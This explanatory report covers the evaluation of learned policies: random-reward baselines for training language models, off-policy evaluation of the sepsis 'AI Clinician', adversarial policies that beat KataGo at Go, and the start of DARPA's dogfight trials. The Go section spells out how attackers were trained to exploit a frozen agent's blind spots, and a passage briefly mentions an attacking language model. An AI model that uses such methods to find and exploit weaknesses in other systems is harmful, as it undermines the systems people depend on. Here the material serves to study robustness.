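Chen and colleagues accept that clipping makes a model's answers more uniform but argue that this does not make them more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ, so the effect is not confined to the Qwen-Math models with suspected leakage. According to them, a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

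Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used the gains from random rewards as a measuring tool. They took copies of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at successive points in its development, and trained each one separately with correct rewards and with coin-flip rewards. They then tested the resulting models on newly generated arithmetic problems.

- Early in pretraining, neither reward helped. The average gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with coin flips.
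- At the end of pretraining, the model started at 2.5%. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and coin flips added 4.3.
- Shortly afterwards, when developers had begun training the model on more selective data, it started at 13.5%, and coin flips added 26.8 points on average.

Leakage of the test questions cannot explain these gains, because the problems were new. To test the account of Chen and colleagues, Mao and colleagues gave the last two copies the same written answers with the same random rewards. When the later copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since both copies received the same answers, something about the later copy other than answer quality must have mattered. The instructions also mattered. Another copy improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when its training prompts contained a request to solve a mathematics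 problem followed by meaningless tokens, but it never exceeded 23% with meaningless tokens alone.

The highest scores in this study need careful interpretation because they come from the luckiest runs. In one comparison, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Across twelve later copies of OLMo-2, the average effect of coin-flip rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points for only three copies.

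A developer who claims that a new reward teaches a model something can test this by training a second copy in the same way but with random rewards. The new reward gets credit only for the improvement beyond what random rewards produce. By that standard, correct rewards taught OLMo-2 a great deal at the end of its pretraining, adding 75 points more than random rewards did.

Even a real gain may mean that the model has become more reliable at things it could already do. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of their own results. In Verma's experiments, training raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. A deployer whose users see only one answer would still benefit. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links how well the model already suited the task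 to several surprising results of this kind, including the claim that one training example can be as effective as a whole dataset.

### How many training runs a small gain needs

Many papers report gains of only a few points, which could easily be differences between seeds. The number of training runs needed to confirm a gain is:

n = 2(z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of runs in each of two arms, one with the new method and one without. Δ is the true gain the experiment should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the final score across runs that differ only in their seeds. z<sub>α</sub> is 1.96 for the usual 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, and z<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of Δ.

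Each arm's average has a variance of σ²/n, so the measured gain, which is the difference between the two averages, has a variance of 2σ²/n and a standard error of √(2σ²/n). To meet both error limits, the true gain must be at least z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>, or 2.8, standard errors. Solving for n gives the formula. Reveron-Fonseca's calculation for the red-ball task is the same, with V in place of 2σ².

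Verma found a standard deviation between seeds (σ) of about 0.05, or 5 points. Detecting a gain of Δ takes about 2 × 2.8² × (σ/Δ)² runs per arm. For a 5-point gain, σ and Δ cancel, so the number is 2 × 2.8² ≈ 15.7, or 16 runs. A 3-point gain needs 44 runs per arm. A 2-point gain needs (5/2)² = 6.25 times as many as a 5-point gain, which is about 98.1, or 99 runs.

The standard deviation must be measured across separate training runs, not across repeated tests of one finished model. Reducing it can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's experiments, storing the model's parameters at lower precision cut the deviation to about a third, which reduced the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. Random rewards increase the deviation. Of the eight runs by Mao and colleagues that gained 26.8 points on average, four ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and the rest far lower, which implies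 a deviation of more than 20 points. With that much variation, confirming a 5-point gain would take over 250 runs per arm.

The formula accounts only for chance. With a deviation of 5 points, the headline 21-point gain in *Spurious Rewards* needs only one run per arm, so it would pass easily even if the baseline was 15 points too low.

Some gains satisfy both requirements. Three separate projects applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated the resulting models in a common set-up, where they scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for the original model. All three also gained at least ten points on two other mathematics tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

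## The AI Clinician: judging a treatment policy from past patient records

A fresh test of a medical treatment policy would mean treating patients with it, so researchers first try to use old records to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed it. A much-debated attempt concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide, according to *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but they differ widely over how much of each to give and when.

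### A policy learned from hospital records

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They developed it on 17,083 intensive care stays at a Boston teaching hospital, taken from the public database MIMIC-III. They then tested it on 79,073 stays in 128 other American intensive care units, taken from a database owned by the equipment maker Philips.

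The team turned the records into a reinforcement learning problem in four steps:

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's care into four-hour steps and summarised each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state.
2. They defined five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors, which gives 25 possible actions.
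3. They set the reward at +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between.
4. They counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. These counts served as a simulated ward, and the algorithm searched it for the policy with the highest expected return.

For safety, the team left out any transition that appeared fewer than five times. They built 500 versions of the model from different random samples of the Boston records and kept the policy with the best lower confidence limit on patients held back from training.

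On the Philips records, the estimated value of this policy was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The *Nature Medicine* paper described the policy's value as "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". It also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time.

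A value of 84.5 is surprisingly high. If a share m of patients die, the value can be at most 100 − 200m, so 84.5 implies that fewer than 8% would die, compared with the 16.4% who died in the Philips hospitals. A treatment that halved deaths from sepsis would be extraordinary, and Komorowski and colleagues noted that all attempts to develop new treatments in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed.

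### How off-policy evaluation works

The figure of 84.5 came from importance sampling, a method of off-policy evaluation. It gives extra weight to patients whom doctors happened to treat as the new policy would have, so that they represent everyone else as well. The calculation has three steps.

1. Estimate the doctors' own policy, π<sub>b</sub>(a | s), which is the probability that they choose action a in state s.
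2. For each patient n, compare how likely the new policy π<sub>e</sub> and the doctors' policy were to produce the treatment that the patient received. The weight is the product of these ratios over all time steps t:

w<sub>n</sub> = ∏<sub>t</sub> π<sub>e</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) / π<sub>b</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)

3. Average the patients' returns R<sub>n</sub> using these weights. The basic estimator divides by the number of patients N, and the weighted estimator divides by the sum of the weights:

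V<sub>basic</sub> = (1/N) Σ w<sub>n</sub>R<sub>n</sub>

V<sub>weighted</sub> = Σ w<sub>n</sub>R<sub>n</sub> / Σ w<sub>n</sub>

Suppose ten patients each had two treatment decisions, and the new policy recommends one action at each decision. Three patients received the recommended action both times. For one of them, doctors choose that action half the time at the first decision and a quarter of the time at the second, so that patient's weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.25 = 8. The other two have weights of 4 and 2, and the remaining seven have a weight of 0.

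If the patients with weights 8 and 2 survived and the patient with weight 4 died, the basic estimate is (800 + 200 − 400) / 10 = 60, and the weighted estimate is 600 / 14, or about 43. If all three had survived, the basic estimate would have been 140, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. The weighted estimator always stays within the scale, but it has some bias in small samples. Komorowski and colleagues used a version of the weighted estimator.

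The effective sample size measures how much evidence remains after the weighting:

n<sub>eff</sub> = (Σ w<sub>n</sub>)² / Σ w<sub>n</sub>²

The effective sample size here is 14² / (64 + 16 + 4), or about 2.3 patients out of ten. It shrinks rapidly as the number of decisions grows. If doctors would pick the new policy's action one time in four at each of ten steps, the chance that a record matches the policy at every step is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Even among the 79,073 Philips stays, there would be a 93% chance of finding no match, and if only one stay matched, it alone would determine the estimate.

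It is realistic to assume that doctors match both recommended doses one time in four. In the Philips records, they gave close to the recommended fluid dose about 36% of the time and close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time. If the two were independent, both would match about 21% of the time.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by evaluating a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. Records with mismatches then still count, but only a little. In the ten-step example, a record with one mismatch would have about 1/300 the weight of a record with none, if the policy spread its 1% over the other actions in the same proportions as the doctors did.

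In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues counted the matches for a similar sepsis policy they had trained on the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a weight above zero. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167.

The 25 patients also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for the whole group. Short stays offer fewer chances for a mismatch between the doctors' treatment and the policy's, so the method favours patients who left or died early.

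### What the records leave out

Importance sampling also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Such a factor, if missing from the records, is called a hidden confounder. For example, a doctor may treat a patient more aggressively because the patient looks much worse than expected from the recorded measurements.

Suppose the records put a group of patients in the same state, although half of them are visibly sicker. A drug lowers everyone's risk of death by ten percentage points, and doctors give it mostly to the sicker half:

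| | Share given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker half | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Healthier half | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Among the patients who received the drug, 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% died. Among those who did not, 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% died. Off-policy evaluation would therefore favour withholding the drug from everyone, although 40% of patients would then die, compared with 30% if everyone received it. The effective sample size would not reveal this error, because half the records match each policy. More records would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

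No statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians what they take into account and checking whether the database includes it.

### The critics and the replies

Komorowski and colleagues also scored a policy that never gives either treatment, and in most of their 500 models it scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, wrote that this "does not pass the smell test". In experiments by Gottesman and colleagues, one weighted estimator also ranked never treating anyone above every other policy. The only records that match such a policy are those of patients who needed no treatment, and most of those patients survive.

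Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They accepted this explanation for the no-treatment policy but denied that it applied to theirs. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it cannot have scored well simply by withholding drugs. This is a fair answer to that charge, but a method that ranks an obviously harmful policy above the doctors' own treatment provides weak evidence for any other policy. The reply also pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That shows that most recommendations had some precedent, but it does little to show that the estimate rested on many patients, since 5% is far below the one in four of the example.

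The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is no better as evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses and found the expected U-shaped curve, lowest at zero. The plots for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match the survivors. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another flaw in their own plot. It averaged the gap over a patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

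Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system from its published description, because they did not yet have the code. They used 5,366 Boston patients who had received both treatments, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. Their policy also had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. Yet in a case they plotted, it recommended no treatment for many hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. They argued that four-hour steps were too coarse. Within one step, a patient's pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The record may then show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug, and an algorithm could learn from this to give vasopressors to people who do not need them.

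Komorowski and colleagues objected that nothing can be proved about their model from a different one trained on different patients, or about any model from one odd case. Both objections are sound, but the case does show that a policy can have a high estimated value and still give advice that alarms a doctor. They conceded that four-hour time steps were "quite coarse" and called them a compromise with the available data.

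The choice of states may matter even more. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the process from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Results on Atari games vary between seeds in a similar way, but here each version would treat patients differently.

The two sides disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that their system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and the original paper had called for clinical trials. Three of its authors also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which advises readers of such studies to check whether the program had all the information doctors used, how large the effective sample was, and whether the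 policy would behave as intended in a new setting.

The AI Clinician team later examined the safety of individual recommendations in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They defined four hazardous decisions, such as leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated or giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high pressure. Doctors had made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded points, and the original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. After the team added a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision and retrained the system, the figure fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors'.

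This check is more informative than a single estimated value because a clinician can examine each hazard, but it still depends on what the records contain. The patients with low blood pressure whom doctors left untreated tended to be less ill in other respects, so some of these "hazardous" decisions may have been deliberate and correct. The retrained system still made most of the decisions labeled hazardous.

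### Newer treatment policies in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have used more hospitals. OVISS, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025, concerns vasopressin, a drug that doctors add when the standard vasopressor, norepinephrine, is not enough. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a summary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), reports that the researchers trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They then tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from data covering 277 hospitals across the United States.

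The learned policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Lesnick, reviewing the study for the website JournalFeed, reports that patients whose treatment agreed with the policy had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81. Lesnick found the result interesting but not a reason to change practice.

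External validation of this kind shows that an association holds in more than one hospital, but it does not remove confounding, because doctors in many hospitals may respond to the same unrecorded signs. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians who read such studies, compares OVISS with earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Those trials found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a confidence interval that included 1 (no effect). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, the odds ratio of 0.81 from the records corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.88, so the records suggest a benefit more than twice as large as the one in the trials.

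In November 2026, *Septischer Schock* in Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported a randomised trial in which starting vasopressin earlier reduced neither mortality nor other bad outcomes. The trial is probably VASSPR, which covered 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, each hospital switched, in a random order, between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reached 0.4.

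The trial weakens the simplest interpretation of OVISS, that giving vasopressin earlier saves lives. It did not test the OVISS policy itself, which adapts its advice to the patient and could still help where a fixed threshold does not.

Trials relevant to the AI Clinician's preference for more vasopressor and less fluid have had a similar result. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, reports that two large randomised trials of early vasopressors showed no improvement in survival. Observational studies had produced conflicting results, mainly because of confounding by severity and inconsistent definitions, according to the review. It describes a benefit for certain types of patient as plausible, so a policy that could identify them might still be valuable.

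Similar claims are appearing for other treatments. VentPilot, published in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes VentPilot's validation on 283 patients in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care resembled the recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Nobody had assigned patients to follow the recommendations, so these patients may have differed from the others in ways that the weighting did not correct for.

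A policy can also score well on average but give poor advice where doctors most need help. Sivaraman and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to evaluate a sepsis treatment model on 6,928 patients. Its policy scored 2.97 points above the doctors' decisions overall, but 1.43 points below them among patients for whom the reasonable treatments varied widely. The confidence interval for this subgroup included zero, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant.

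### What a trial adds

A randomised trial deals with hidden confounders by letting chance decide who gets the treatment. In the example of the two halves, a coin flip would put equal shares of sicker and healthier patients in each arm. The trial would then give the correct death rates, 30% with the drug and 40% without, even if nobody knew that the two halves existed.

Every patient in a trial also counts fully towards the result. The formula for the number of training runs also gives the number of patients needed in each arm, using p(1 − p) as the variance, where p is the share of patients in that arm who die. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18% takes about 6,000 patients per arm. If the AI Clinician really cut deaths from 16.4% to below 8%, a trial with about 220 patients per arm would probably show it.

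A trial also measures what happens when doctors receive the advice, which may differ from what happens if they always follow it. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment in which 228 critical care physicians chose treatments for up to six complex written cases. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and those who saw the model's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time. Following the recommendation every time would have scored only 31.8%, but many physicians adjusted poor advice into something better. The gain over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and no real patients were involved, but the experiment shows that the quality of a policy's advice can poorly predict the quality of the resulting care.

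Even a trial's result applies only to the version of the policy that the hospitals used and to patients like those who took part, and it may no longer hold if the developers retrain the system or standard treatment changes. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, found that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment was still retrospective.

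### When past decisions are the only evidence

Power companies, emergency services and armed forces also have records of expert decisions in situations where nobody would let an untested program act. These records are most useful for judging small changes to existing practice, because more of them match the new policy. If experts choose the new policy's action 90% of the time at each of ten steps, about 35% of records match it throughout, compared with about one in a million if they choose it 25% of the time.

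A buyer can ask a supplier how many records effectively support an estimate and how those cases differ from the rest. The buyer can also ask for the scores of some deliberately bad policies, such as doing nothing or acting at random. If doing nothing appears to beat the experts, the supplier's score for its own policy is weak evidence. The buyer should then ask the experts what unrecorded information they had when they made their decisions.

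An organisation can also collect better records before it runs a new policy. Where experts consider two options equally good, it can choose between them at random and record the probability of each choice. Hidden factors cannot influence those choices, and the importance weights for them are known exactly. The results can help decide which policies deserve live testing in stages. But in a conflict, these records may soon be out of date, because an opponent can change tactics in response to the new policy.

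## Go programs: strong average play with losses an opponent can force

The board game Go is useful for studying opponents who adapt because its rules are exact, both players can see the whole board, and the best programs play far better than any human. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of an opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

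### Self-play and what a rating measures

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top professionals, by four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes how it learned. After imitating human moves, the program improved through self-play, playing against earlier versions of itself. The training algorithm made the program's moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The engineers trained a second network to judge positions by predicting who won when the program played itself. Ideally this network would have estimated the chance of beating the strongest possible opponent, but nobody had data on such games.

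KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself, without human games. Its opponent therefore improves as fast as it does, but it practises only against the styles of play that arise in those games.

A rating is similarly limited because it is calculated from results against the opponents a player happened to meet. Ratings predict results against new opponents well if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats B will also beat anyone B beats. A high rating in Go doesn't prove that strength in Go is transitive, and in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, it isn't.

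### Average-case and worst-case performance

Let R(π, o) be the expected return of policy π against opponent o. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, this is the policy's win rate. Two different summaries are possible:

J<sub>average</sub>(π) = E<sub>o∼D</sub>[R(π, o)]

J<sub>worst</sub>(π) = min<sub>o∈O</sub> R(π, o)

D is the distribution of opponents the policy usually meets, and O is the set of all permitted opponents. Suppose O contains 10,000 opponents, and a program wins 99.9% of its games against 9,999 of them and 2.7% against the last. Its average win rate across O is 99.89%, and its worst is 2.7%. If D leaves out that last opponent, no number of test games against opponents drawn from D will reveal the weakness. Conditional value at risk, which exposed the lander's crashes, would not reveal it either.

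Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so nobody can calculate an agent's worst-case performance. Researchers instead train an adversarial policy, an opponent built to exploit one particular agent. If this opponent succeeds, it proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed attack proves much less because a better attacker may exist.

The answer also depends on which opponents O includes. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studies games in which agents must cooperate. An unrestricted adversary can sabotage such a game, so every policy scores zero and the test is useless. When the researchers excluded self-sabotage, they still found a partner that cut one policy's score from 240 to 4.6. That policy had learned in self-play to expect both agents to step around each other clockwise.

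### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, gave their attacker "gray-box" access to KataGo. The attacker could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not read the network's internal weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. They trained the adversary as follows:

1. They froze KataGo, so that it could not adapt.
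2. The adversary started from a random network and played against the frozen program. It learned only from its own moves, since its aim was to beat KataGo and not to copy it.
3. Like KataGo, the adversary looked ahead before each move. To predict KataGo's replies, it queried KataGo's network instead of its own.
4. It first faced an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version or to one that searched further ahead.

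The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules for computer Go gave the adversary more points. It trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

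Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and its wins could not be dismissed as a scoring technicality. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

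This "cyclic" attack also worked without the patch. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. More search helped, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95% interval runs from about 58% to 84%.

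The adversary is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, shows Tony Wang, a novice, beating it convincingly. The novice beats the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats top professionals, so strength in Go is not transitive.

Humans could also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the method against several other leading programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

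### Three defences and their fresh attackers

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win one game in 50 against the new network, even when the network used only 32 visits. After further training against the updated program, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

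In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, which Wu had by then continued for longer, and two others. In one, iterated adversarial training, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in each of nine rounds, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the old design caused the blind spot for large rings, the new one might remove it.

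| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same network | Same attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
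| Same network | Same attack | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same network | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. The other attackers in the table all used rings, though of different shapes. To a human, these rings are minor variations that can all be beaten the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring first. Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur can do this virtually every time.

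The arms race did produce some protection. The final network beat all the earlier adversaries, and the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games once KataGo had 4,096 visits. However, the hardening weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The original version won 66% of its games against the hardened one when both used 4,096 visits.

The vision transformer experiment shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The experiment does not show that such programs can be beaten with little computation, because the transformer's attacker used more than four times as much as the transformer did, a ratio that was high because the team had trained the transformer only briefly. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play itself,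 because a program that plays only against its equal may never explore the positions that would correct its mistake.

They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, which leaves some hope that training against enough varied attacks would work. The obstacle is finding those attacks, because training the attackers in the arms race took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

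### Results from 2025 and 2026

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026). In the deciding game Shin avoided fights and protected his lead. Pelrine, a much weaker player who knew about the blind spot, had won while giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

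*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a hybrid of the two network designs against the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues judge the hybrid more robust but still vulnerable. Recent studies outside Go have found the same pattern of a patch followed by a new attack. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies networks that correct errors in quantum computers, adversarial training cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker trained from scratch then found a different weak point. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that retraining the victims was not a good defence in the video game StarCraft II, and that their resistance collapsed when they faced retrained attackers in different numbers.

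Since then, progress has mostly been in finding attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a fast method that finds situations in which an agent fails without training an attacker, which could reduce the computation that limited the arms race in Go. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking language model alongside a varied group of defenders. Defenders that faced learning attackers became more robust than those that faced fixed ones. Attackers trained against fixed defenders did well mainly against those defenders and tended to repeat the same strategies. Both findings support using varied attacks, but neither study shows that a Go program can now withstand a new attacker.

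### Would an enemy have the same advantages?

A military agent trained by self-play, such as one for air combat, could have such blind spots. Whether an enemy could find and use them depends partly on access to the agent. The cyclic adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained against, so keeping a system secret does protect it from an automated attack. Secrecy offers less protection from people who understand the attack, since Pelrine beat Leela Zero with a method learned from games against KataGo. An enemy might likewise develop an attack using a similar system or a captured copy.

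The Go attackers could also fail as often as they liked. Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 days of computation on one graphics processor. It faced increasingly strong versions of KataGo, but each version was frozen and could not adapt to the attack. An air force cannot lose thousands of aircraft to find one trick, and its opponent may retrain or withdraw the agent after the first unexpected loss. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence, in which the program keeps updating while an attacker is still learning. The attacking air force could practise in a simulator instead, but this works only if the simulated agent behaves like the real one.

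Even a weak attack can be enough if the attacker can easily try again. An attacker who succeeds 4% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.96<sup>50</sup>). This matters little when the defender loses only one game for each success, but it matters a great deal when a single success can sink a ship.

Compared with a Go player, an opponent in air combat is also less free to act in some ways and freer in others. A Go player sees the whole board and places each stone exactly where intended, whereas a pilot works with imperfect sensors and the limits of an aircraft, which makes a long, precise trap harder to set. But a Go player can make only legal moves, while an enemy may jam a radio or disable a weapon. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested an adversary that removes some of an agent's options in poker and other games. In the largest poker game,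 choosing which options to remove gave the adversary 4.8 times the advantage of removing them at random, and longer training did not help the victims recover.

Judging any weapon by its worst result against every conceivable opponent would be too strict, and human pilots have exploitable habits too. Tseng and colleagues propose more practical measures. One is whether the system loses in situations where a competent human would not. Another is the amount of computation needed to train an opponent that beats it. Researchers can only put an upper limit on that amount, because someone may always find an attack that needs less.

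The nine-round defence shows how easily a test can overstate safety. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page from the Go project, describes a second separately trained attacker that won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. An evaluator who tried only the two separately trained attackers at 4,096 visits would have seen KataGo win at least 95% of its games. But the last adversary of the arms race beat the same network 59% of the time at the same number of visits.

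## Fighter aircraft: from simulated dogfights to flight tests

A policy trained to fly a fighter has to fly a real aircraft before anyone can ask how it would cope with a real enemy. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has worked on this since 2019 in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The programme started with dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft whose pilots can see each other, because human pilots have to master these before they go on to more complicated missions.

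### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The programme's first step was a contest in a simulator. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) write in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that it was meant to explore whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. Eight teams took part. At the final event in August 2020, the agent from Heron Systems won the tournament and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five bouts to none. Lockheed Martin's agent came second and also won all five of its bouts against a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

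In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) explain the rules of the trials and how they trained the Lockheed Martin agent. The simulator modelled the flight of an F-16 in detail. Fifty times per simulated second, it gave the agent exact data on its own aircraft and on the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and remaining health. The agent then set the throttle and the controls for roll, pitch and yaw.

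Neither aircraft fired anything. An agent did damage whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2° wide in front of the agent's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was:

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

This gives 1.0 at 500 feet and 0.4 at 2,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a bout with no loser after 300 seconds was a draw.

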